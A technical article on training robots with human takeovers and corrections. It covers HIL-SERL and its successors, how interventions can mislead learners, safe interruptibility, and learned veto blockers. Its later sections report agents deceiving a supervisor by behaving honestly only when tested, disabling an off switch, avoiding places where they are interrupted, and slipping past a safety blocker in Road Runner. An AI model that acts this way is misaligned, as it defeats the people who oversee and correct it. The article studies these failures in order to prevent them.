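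A takeover is informative even if the correction is poor, because it shows that the supervisor wanted the agent to stop what it was doing. *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018) describes an early method that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every step under human control. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the task reward altogether. Their agent gets −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for everything else. They give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard, whereas the penalty teaches it to avoid situations that require hard braking. A robot arm trained this way for 20 minutes could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres at every attempt.

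HIL-SERL, which two of the same researchers later developed with others, restores the reward for finishing the task and treats corrections as more experience for the critic to score. Luo, Xu and colleagues described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The method has since become a standard point of comparison for training robots with live corrections.

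### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

The first step is to train a classifier to detect success from camera images. An operator steers the robot through the task and presses a button whenever the task is complete, which labels the images. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else are enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes. The classifier then supplies the reward, 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The classifiers were typically at least 95% accurate, and the team collected extra images of cases that a classifier got wrong.

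Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. The agent then begins to practise, using camera images and the arm's sensors to choose ten actions a second. For tasks that involve contact, a separate controller limits the force of each movement so random exploration doesn't break anything. The supervisor holds a SpaceMouse, a joystick-like device that moves in three dimensions, and can override the agent at any step.

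The agent's own steps go into a second buffer, for practice, and the supervisor's corrections go into both buffers. Each update draws half its data from each buffer, so human actions get far more weight than their share of the steps would give them. In the task of inserting a memory card, 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps each would total no more than 2,000 steps, compared with 32,000 steps of practice. If the supervisor controlled a tenth of the practice steps, human actions would still make up 55% of the data in an average update, because they would account for all the data from the demonstration buffer and a tenth of the data from the practice buffer.

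The updates are off-policy, and the critic scores human and robot actions by the same rule. A slow correction that ends in success is therefore valued as a slow success, and the agent can still find a better way to do the task.

Early in training, the supervisor intervenes often and for long stretches to show the agent ways to complete the task from various states. As the agent improves, the interventions become shorter and rarer. In all the tasks with live corrections, the intervention rate eventually fell to zero.

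### What it achieved

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the system on computer and furniture assembly, two-arm tasks, and fast movements such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. For most tasks, they compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs and roughly as many interventions per run. The table shows some of the results, each from 100 trials without human help.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per run, imitation → HIL-SERL |
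|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 → 4.8 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 → 6.7 |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 → 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 → 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 → 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | not given |
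| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 → 3.8 |

HIL-SERL's average success rate across all the tasks was 100%, about double imitation's 49.7%. Its average run took 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for imitation, making it 1.8 times as fast. Training took the often-quoted 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took six hours.

The gain varies widely by task, from almost nothing on the cable clip to the difference between failure and success on the timing belt. The averages also include Jenga and pan flipping, for which the imitating agents had demonstrations but no corrections. The Jenga agent had no live corrections under HIL-SERL either, because the movement is too fast for a person to correct. Without those two tasks, imitation averages 54%, so the gain is still large.

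The training times don't measure how much of the work people did. Besides intervening, a person had to reset the scene between runs in five of the tasks, including the timing belt, and judge every attempt in the Jenga task. People have to keep doing this work after the last intervention.

### Demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL combines human data with a learning method, and either could be responsible for the gains. Luo, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system on three tasks to find out. These are the success rates:

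| Human data | Learning method | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations | Imitation | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| 200 demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% | not tested |
| 20 demonstrations, plus corrections | Reinforcement learning (HIL-SERL) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

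Reinforcement learning made no progress without human data. Demonstrations alone were enough for the flipping task, but the difficult tasks needed both corrections and a method that could improve on them. On the dashboard task, reinforcement learning failed with 200 demonstrations but succeeded in every trial with 20 demonstrations plus corrections. An imitation agent that also received corrections succeeded in only 41% of trials.

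Corrections also account for most of HIL-SERL's lead over other reinforcement learning methods. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, HIL-SERL averaged 49% on these tasks. IBRL, which combines a policy trained by imitation with one trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 57% with the same number of demonstrations.

The team did not test corrections without demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first 20 recordings are necessary once a supervisor is present. The figures also don't include the spread across repeated training runs, and a second run might come out differently.

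### Why the agent can overtake its supervisor

An imitating agent is trained to do exactly what the supervisor would do, so if the supervisor hesitates before pushing the card in, copying the hesitation counts as correct. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the return, so the supervisor's actions matter only through their results.

As with the plug, discounting favours speed. In the memory-card task, the discount factor was 0.97 per step, with ten steps a second. At the start of a run, a success after 8.3 seconds, the imitating agent's average, is worth about 0.08, while one after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23. The critic's estimate is therefore almost three times as high for the faster run, although no one demonstrated or asked for it. Practice also takes the agent into states that no one demonstrated. When researchers forced the grippers open mid-task, the trained agents picked the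 object up again and carried on.

Luo, Dong and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument for their method, which learns only from the timing of takeovers. Let V\* be the return of the best possible policy, V_exp the return the supervisor would get by doing the task, and V_ref the return of the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the agent. Apart from an error term that both methods share, the agent's shortfall from the best policy is at most

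imitation: V\* − V_exp

learning from takeovers: the smaller of V\* − V_exp and V\* − V_ref

Suppose the best return is 1, a supervisor with a joystick manages 0.6, and the same person can recognise play worth 0.9. The imitating agent may fall short of the best return by up to 0.4, and the other agent by up to 0.1. The second bound is smaller here because people can often spot a mistake that they couldn't correct well themselves. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict how two particular agents will perform.

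Experiments with simulated supervisors fit the theory. In one, a two-legged walking robot was trained by a supervisor that scored about 20 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The agent that learned from the timing of takeovers scored 103, and the one that learned by HG-DAgger scored 12. When the supervisor took over at random moments instead of after poor actions, the first agent scored only 19, so its advantage depended on well-timed takeovers. With an expert supervisor, one version of HG-DAgger did slightly better than learning from the timing of takeovers. Imitation can also surpass the supervisor, as when HG-DAgger scored 29 in a pen-turning task with a supervisor that scored about 10.

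The evidence that a real robot has outperformed its human supervisor is weaker than the word "superhuman" in the HIL-SERL paper suggests. The paper's main results compare the agents' speed with that of agents trained by imitation, not with the operators' own times. In one direct comparison from a later study, a trained robot routed a cable in 57 steps, while the fastest of 20 human demonstrations took 61. The researchers chose the robot's run to examine the critic, so it shows that a robot can outperform its supervisor but not how often this happens.

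### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

That study is by a group at Tsinghua University. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, adapted the public HIL-SERL code to their own robot and compared it with HG-DAgger and a new method. All the agents started from the same 20 demonstrations. The order of the two older methods reversed:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
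| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Assembling gears | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing a two-branched cable | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The plug task closely resembles the USB task that HIL-SERL had learned in its own laboratory. The most likely explanation is training time. ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes of practice to reach 90% success, while the original HIL-SERL agents trained for at least an hour and the USB agent for two and a half hours. Teegavarapu and colleagues had similar results when four people trained simulated robots with six methods. HIL-SERL failed to learn within the allotted number of steps and required much more effort from the supervisors. On a real robot, the researchers had to extend training on one task before the baselines succeeded often enough to report. Both groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own method,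 which they presumably knew better how to run. Even so, a team that reproduces HIL-SERL should not count on the published training times.

ReF-HIL makes two main changes. The first addresses the slow spread of value backwards from a success, a particular problem in long tasks. A separate critic learns from successful human runs and from runs that the supervisor marked as beyond rescue. Training then penalises the main critic for valuing a human-like action below the separate critic's estimate. The system also lowers the value of up to ten agent actions before each takeover. Without this use of human experience, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7%.

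The second change is a "fence" around the actions that people have taken in similar states. Training pulls the agent back if it leaves the fence, but inside it the agent can follow the critic with no penalty for differing from the human. The fence added 18.3 percentage points on the cable task, but gear assembly went better without it, with 100% success in about half the time. When the researchers added a pull towards human-like actions inside the fence, success on the cable task after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%. They ran each version only once, but the result is consistent with the argument that constant imitation holds an agent back.

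Robot hands with many joints are a harder test, because there are more ways to move and most of them drop the object. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a hand with 16 joints on five tasks, such as picking up a LEGO piece and opening a drawer. They wrote their own version of HIL-SERL's central mechanism rather than running HIL-SERL itself, which was built for simpler grippers. In their version, the agent learns small adjustments to a fixed policy that imitates demonstrations. Across the five tasks, the imitating policy alone succeeded in 70 of 130 trials, compared with 95 after reinforcement learning without a supervisor and 93 when takeovers were added.

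The supervisor thus made no measurable difference to the final agent, although the takeovers may have protected the hand during training. This may be because the supervisor took over only when the hand had lost its grip or was about to leave the permitted area, and returned control as soon as the danger had passed, so the agent saw few examples of the task done well. The starting policy also succeeded more than half the time, so the agent could find the reward without help. Corrections made the most difference in HIL-SERL's dashboard task, where the agent never succeeded without them.

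The team's full method, WHIRL, reached 122 of 130 with the same operator and the same rule. It trains a model to predict what will happen next, including whether the operator is about to take over, and steers the policy away from actions that make a takeover likely. The prediction affects which actions the policy chooses but not the reward or the critic, so that one operator's habits don't become part of the task. In the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for the version without the model. Yin and colleagues used one operator, who knew which method was running, and trained each agent once. The gain over the version with takeovers alone is statistically clear for the three picking tasks but only suggestive for the two with drawers.

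### Running the training

These studies used similar numbers of demonstrations. HIL-SERL used 20 to 30, ReF-HIL 20, Q-OIL 10 to 20 and WHIRL 15 to 30. Recording many more is probably a poor use of an operator's time. In the pan-flipping task, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. If the agent still can't finish the task after 20 or 30 demonstrations, the dashboard result suggests that the next hour is better spent on corrections than on recording more.

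The supervisor should take over when the robot is heading for a state it can't recover from, or when it is stuck and would need a long time to get free, but not just because it is doing the task differently. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) illustrates this with an automated teacher in a driving simulator. When the teacher took over every time the learner acted differently, interventions stayed frequent and the car stayed behind the vehicle in front. When it took over only to make a better move, interventions soon became rare and the car learned to overtake.

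Takeovers should usually be short. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that agents improved faster when the supervisor made a specific correction and then let them explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, because this leads the critic to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. Longer takeovers are useful at the start, when the agent has not yet seen how to succeed from the states it gets into. Long sessions also exhaust the supervisor, which is another reason to keep takeovers brief. Huang and colleagues include the burden of takeovers in what their driving agent learns to minimise. Poor or inconsistent corrections can mislead the agent, so it helps to write down the rule for takeovers before training starts, as Yin and colleagues did.

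An intervention rate near zero is a reason to consider stopping training, but a tired supervisor also intervenes less. The team should therefore run a batch of trials without human help and stop only if the agent succeeds often enough in those. If the agent succeeds but is slow, more practice may be worthwhile even without a supervisor, because discounting still rewards faster runs.

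## How interventions can mislead the learner

Methods that learn from takeovers usually assume either that the agent's last action before a takeover was bad or that the person's next actions are good. Both assumptions often fail with real supervisors. Even a good correction can mislead the agent if the update rule credits the wrong step.

### How good real corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls rather than after an especially bad action, and they also graded the corrections that followed. Their 24 runs with eight supervisors covered three simulated tasks and about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. They trained a strong reference agent for each task and used its critic to estimate how many steps from the goal each action left the robot. They divided this by the figure for the best action, so a perfect action scores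 1 and higher scores are worse. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's own in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% by chance.

These grades are somewhat harsh, because the reference agent's own choices count as perfect by definition. A person who grasps an object from the left gets a lower grade if the reference agent would grasp it from the right, even if both grasps work. Such differences in strategy can also disrupt training. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) points out that imitating a mixed store of corrections keeps pulling the policy between different solutions, even after the policy has improved.

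The timing of takeovers is unreliable too. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 33 actions in that time, so a penalty on the last action before a takeover may fall on a harmless one.

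Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a critic that predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. During practice, the agent considers several actions and takes the one whose worst predicted returns are highest. It therefore tends to avoid even actions that only sometimes lead to a takeover. Its success rate was 22% higher than that of RLIF, the method that penalises the action just before each takeover.

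Because human runs are slow and expensive, researchers often develop such methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well these stand in for people. They ranked the six algorithms from their two-task trial with four human supervisors by final success rate, then repeated the trial with three programs as the supervisor. One took over at random, as often as people did, another reacted to poor actions, and the third to a lack of recent progress. Only the progress-based program reproduced the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0). Results with the program that reacted to poor actions favoured HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections.

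Six algorithms is a small sample, and two of them were versions of the researchers' own method. The progress-based program was also poor at predicting individual takeovers. On data held back for testing, it found 60.6% of the steps where people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened. The program that reacted to poor actions did worse, at 44.9% and 11.4%. RLIF's best simulated results came from a supervisor that reacted to poor actions, so they may not carry over to real people.

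### A bonus that rewards the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that corrections work better as hints about where to explore than as examples to copy. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the agent a bonus reward for each step under human control, which makes it more likely to try similar actions itself.

With an ordinary critic, this bonus has a serious side effect, which is that it rewards the agent for getting into situations that need correction. Suppose the bonus is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The plug arm makes a bad move, and the supervisor corrects it for one step. The bonus adds 1 to the value of the corrected action. The update for the bad move includes the discounted value of the next state, where the correction took place, so it can raise the bad move's value by as much as 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The value of the move before that can rise by as much as 0.90.

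Longer takeovers make this worse. If the supervisor controls ten steps, the bad move can gain up to 7.6 in reward, while finishing the task earns only 1. Teegavarapu and colleagues mostly used a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, but even then a 50-step takeover could pass almost 0.98 back to the bad move.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics towards different targets:

task critic: reward + γ × task critic's value of the next state

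optimistic critic: reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next state

The policy follows the optimistic critic. In the example, the corrected action still gains 1, but the bad move gains nothing because its update uses a later value that never included the bonus. The bonus also tends to fade where it does harm. If it leads the agent to adopt a poor human action, the agent then takes that action unaided and earns no bonus, so the action's average value falls.

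In simulation, the version with two critics worked about equally well with any bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic performed worse as the bonus grew. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

A comparison on a two-armed robot isolates the effect of the bonus, because with the bonus set to zero Q-OIL is the same as the baseline:

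| Task | Success, no bonus | Success, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, no bonus → Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% → 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% → 10.7% |

Each coffee figure comes from only ten trials. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, and methods that imitate corrections were competitive when a simulated supervisor always succeeded.

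### Credit for a rescued run

A mistake can earn undeserved credit even without a bonus. Suppose the arm tilts the plug, the supervisor straightens it, and the run succeeds 30 steps after the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.98, the final reward is worth 55% of its value at the moment of the mistake. Some of that credit is fair once the agent can straighten the plug by itself, but until then it reflects the supervisor's skill.

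Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct for this with a method called PACT, which first finds the part of the run that went wrong. A model trained on 20 demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. A faulty stretch starts where this estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, and ends when the estimate recovers or the person takes over.

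PACT then compares the critic's values for the person's and the agent's actions at the moment of takeover. If the agent's action has the higher value, PACT treats the difference as a sign that the critic overrates the faulty stretch, and lowers the training targets there. For example, if the critic gives the agent's action 0.6 and the person's 0.4, the target falls by 0.2 for the last step of the stretch, about 0.04 for the middle step and 0.01 for the first. The reductions are smaller for earlier steps because those steps are less clearly to blame. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

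Across five tasks on a real robot, PACT raised average success from HIL-SERL's 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the intervention rate from 47.1% to 32.3%. The critic correction seems to matter most. After 30 minutes on an insertion task, the full method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the pull on the policy.

On the faulty stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return that followed in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. PACT's critic underestimated it in all five, by 0.04 to 0.15, and its error was larger than HIL-SERL's in four. PACT therefore overcorrects, yet its agents learned faster, probably because undervaluing a bad stretch only steers the agent away from it, while overvaluing it encourages the agent to repeat it.

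PACT sides with the person whenever the critic disagrees, which is risky if human actions are better only 51.8–69.9% of the time. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, rely on the critic instead. Their agent follows a correction more strongly the higher the critic rates it above the policy's current choice. The target for this strength is

1 / (1 + exp(−(value of the human action − value of the policy's action)))

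The formula gives a correction a weight of 0.5 when the two actions are equally good. If values lie between 0 and 1, the weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so poor corrections count for less but still have some influence. The two methods have not been compared directly. It seems sensible to trust the person more at the start, when the critic has been trained on few successes, and the critic more later.

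Ranking the two actions correctly may still not be enough. The *ReF-HIL* paper notes that human actions can stay undervalued even after PACT's correction, so it adds a separate critic trained on successful human runs.

### Hesitant corrections on a humanoid robot

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than nudging a robot arm with a joystick. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system in which the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and has to match the robot's posture before taking control of its body and hands. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull a hand back or carry on from a position close to failure.

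ROVE divides a corrected run into the agent's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage. Nearly every step carries a penalty of 1, and the end of the adaptation stage carries a penalty of 500, so the learner treats the operator's fumbling as part of the failure and assigns high value only to the recovery.

ROVE's critic also gives outcomes above its current estimate more weight than those below it. Suppose a state led to a return of −100 half the time and −500 the other half. An ordinary critic would learn the average, −300. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for instance, ROVE's critic would learn −140, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The system then labels the 30% of movements that most exceed the critic's estimate as good, and trains the policy to distinguish good movements from the rest and produce them.

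Over three rounds of practice and correction, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. An agent that imitated all the corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated, as the operators had.

The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. Success at the whiteboard fell from 80% to 50% in a test that both moved the penalty to the start of the takeover and made the critic look further ahead. Looking further ahead reduced success to 65% on its own, which leaves a difference of three trials out of 20 that could be due to moving the penalty.

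### Learning to avoid or seek interruption

A person who stops an agent also changes how much reward it can collect. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to fetch boxes and never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

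Whether it learns this depends on what its update rule takes as the agent's next action. Two classic algorithms differ on this point:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action actually taken in the next state

If a person overrides the next action, Sarsa uses the person's action in its update, while Q-learning still uses the best one available.

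A numerical example from the same paper, adapted here to the warehouse robot, shows the effect. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in earns 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Going out earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but at every second step the supervisor may force an action that earns 0. Suppose this happens half the time.

Q-learning assigns going out a value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is more than the 1.8 for staying in, so its agent goes out. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken, including forced ones. The second step is worth at most 2 if uninterrupted and at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 if interrupted, for an average of at most 1.5. Going out is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the Sarsa agent stays in, where nobody interrupts it. If the forced action earned more than the robot's own, Sarsa could make the agent seek interruptions.

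Sarsa can avoid this with a small change to its update, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy whenever a person overrides the agent, instead of the person's action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that an agent using either this version of Sarsa or Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it couldn't do if it were always interrupted in the same place. The stop command must therefore sometimes fail during training, though less and less often. Under one of their schedules, about 7% of commands could still fail after a million steps. That failure rate would be unacceptable for an emergency stop, so the guarantee does not fully cover such cases.

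Q-learning does not protect against a leaking bonus, because the bonus is part of the reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the leak on a small grid, where a Q-learning agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

### Overrides, off switches and whisky

An on-policy algorithm can ignore interruptions just as Q-learning, which is off-policy, does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows this with virtual Sarsa, an on-policy version of Sarsa that takes the next action from the agent's own policy. Ordinary Sarsa, which the paper calls empirical Sarsa, is also on-policy but does not ignore interruptions.

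In one of their experiments, an agent chose between a real task and a simulated copy, and could either do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The real task paid 2 for honest work and 3 for cheating, and the simulated one paid 0 and 1. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation. If it cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task, and the agent got −3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs:

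| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats in both | The supervisor stops it |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats in both | Nobody checks the simulated task |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest in the simulation, cheats in the real task | It deceives the supervisor |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they take every effect of the supervisor into account. They received the most reward here, but Langlois and Everitt consider the first two algorithms arguably preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

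Algorithms that ignore overrides can also ignore harmful changes to their actions. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, though they left their off switch alone in a separate test. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Overrides and whisky both make the agent carry out a different action from the one it chose, and these algorithms treat the two cases alike.

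A developer can separate motor faults from human takeovers by choosing which action the system records. For a faulty motor, it should record the movement the agent chose, so that the fault counts as part of the environment and the agent learns to allow for it. For a takeover, it should record the person's action, so that an algorithm like Q-learning doesn't include the override's effects in its value estimates.

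*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, still describes research on modified actions as the closest formal account of the interruptions it studies. But the guarantees in that research assume far more training than a robot gets. HIL-SERL's update uses the policy's own next action, so in theory takeovers should not distort its value estimates. Yet Liu and colleagues found inflated estimates before takeovers. HIL-SERL's critic is a neural network that trains for only an hour or two, on data in which people chose many of the actions.

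### When avoiding takeovers is the goal

Some methods, such as RLIF, penalise takeovers so that the agent learns to avoid them. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* that this works when the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best policy, because the agent can then avoid takeovers only by following that policy. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent one kind of accident, many useless policies also avoid takeovers.

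In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stops a simulated spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF, which penalizes interventions, learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. Their method, RIFT, keeps the penalty but also discourages the agent from departing too far from an earlier, partly competent policy. The agent trained with RIFT landed successfully.

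Supervisors are usually advised to take over only when necessary, but an agent learns little about how to do the task from rare takeovers. When supervisors follow this advice, training should combine a penalty for takeovers with a reward for success or a reasonable starting policy.

### Signs in the training logs

To tell these faults apart, a team needs to log who controlled each step, the action the policy proposed, the action the robot took, and the critic's estimate. It should also record bonuses and penalties separately from the task reward and regularly test the agent without human help.

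| Fault | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus leaks to earlier steps | Values before takeovers rise above the highest return the task allows, and takeovers don't become rarer | Use two critics or remove the bonus |
| A rescue gives credit to a mistake | On the steps before a takeover, the critic's values exceed the return that follows | Lower the targets on the faulty stretch, as PACT does |
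| The agent copies clumsy corrections | Without help, it hesitates or succeeds less often than before the corrections | Imitate less, and treat the operator's adaptation stage as part of the failure |
| Corrections follow different strategies | In similar states, human actions fall into separate groups and the policy swings between them | Agree on one strategy, or weaken corrections that the critic rates no higher than the policy's choice |
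| Takeovers come at irregular times | The delay between a stall and a takeover varies widely | Write down a rule for takeovers, or use a critic that predicts a range of returns |
| The agent avoids takeovers without doing the task | The intervention rate falls, but success without help does not rise | Add a reward for success, or keep the agent close to a reasonable earlier policy |
| The agent avoids places where people interrupt it | It visits those places less often, even when the best route leads through them | Use the agent's own next action in the update |

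The second sign can miss part of the problem, because the return in a rescued run includes the person's contribution. A critic can predict that return perfectly and still overestimate what the agent can do alone. A stricter test is to start the robot in states where takeovers usually happen, let it continue without help, and compare its returns with the critic's values.

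## Reducing the supervisor's work in training

HIL-SERL needs a person at the joystick as long as the robot may need correcting. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) object in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that operators tire, their reaction times vary, and every hour of training takes an hour of skilled labour. The operator may also do much of the robot's work. When researchers at Nanyang Technological University ran HIL-SERL on five tasks for *UniIntervene++*, the operator controlled 54% of the training steps on average, and 77% when the robot was learning to fold a towel.

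### One person, several robots

Sharing one operator among several robots is an obvious way to save labor. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload from timings of a single robot. In the most demanding of four tasks, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help, so ten such robots would keep one operator busy 31% of the time (10 × 42 ÷ 1,365). In the least demanding task, they would keep the operator busy 8.5% of the time.

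These averages don't limit how many robots can call for help at once. If the robots in the demanding task got into trouble independently, two or more would need help at the same moment about 4% of the time. But interventions cluster early in training, as *SHaRe-RL* (2025) also reports, so ten robots that started training together would all need the operator in the same first minutes. *Reverse to Advance* therefore proposes staggering their training and queuing the remaining calls, but its estimate does not test this.

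Switching between robots takes effort too. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which supervising more robots raised operators' workload and could make them less aware of the situation. It also describes Fleet-DAgger, a method that directs the operator to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, but assumes that people can switch instantly. *HELP* (2026) divides the work between a floor operator, who watches and resets the robots, and a teleoperator with a virtual-reality headset, who takes over whichever robot needs help. Teleoperation is harder to learn than the floor operator's job, since learning to do it well for a task such as inserting test tubes can take weeks or months.

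### A classifier that learns the vetoes

Several robots can share one human supervisor, but a machine can also learn to do some of the supervising. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with vetoes. They wanted an agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, even at the start of training. An action counted as catastrophic if the supervisor would not accept it under any circumstances. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't meet this standard, because the agent has to try an action, or a similar one, to learn that it is bad.

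Their method has three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down video game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of its reward. The system stores every state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
2. The game stops while a neural network, called the blocker, learns to predict the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low at first, so that it stops many harmless actions but misses as few catastrophes as possible. They then raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game.
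3. The person leaves, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker checks every action and never stops doing so.

Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers treated certain game events as catastrophes. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these events in each game.

| Game | Event declared catastrophic | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
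| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

A supervisor with no skill at the game could prevent all of these events at the last moment. Many real accidents can't be prevented that late. For example, a fast car may no longer be able to stop by the time a collision looks certain.

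Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty alone would be enough. After the first stage, these agents still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked them from causing one. They continued to take some catastrophic actions. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer receives the penalty there, so later updates can erase what it learned. Even after an agent mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both learning and the randomness in the agent's choices. A blocker therefore has to stay in place at least as long as the agent keeps learning.

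The person's work can be reused, though. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe when the team attached it to agents with other designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

### How an agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment on the first level repeats part of that level and earns more points than it would on the second. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were mostly rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The blocker failed to detect the danger, probably because this position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Reward models similarly become less reliable as agents find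 behaviour that the models misjudge.

The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Few other uses of 20 minutes are likely to improve safety as much, so a team should check its labels before collecting more. But even at the lower rate, 16 million frames would include about 1,600 deaths.

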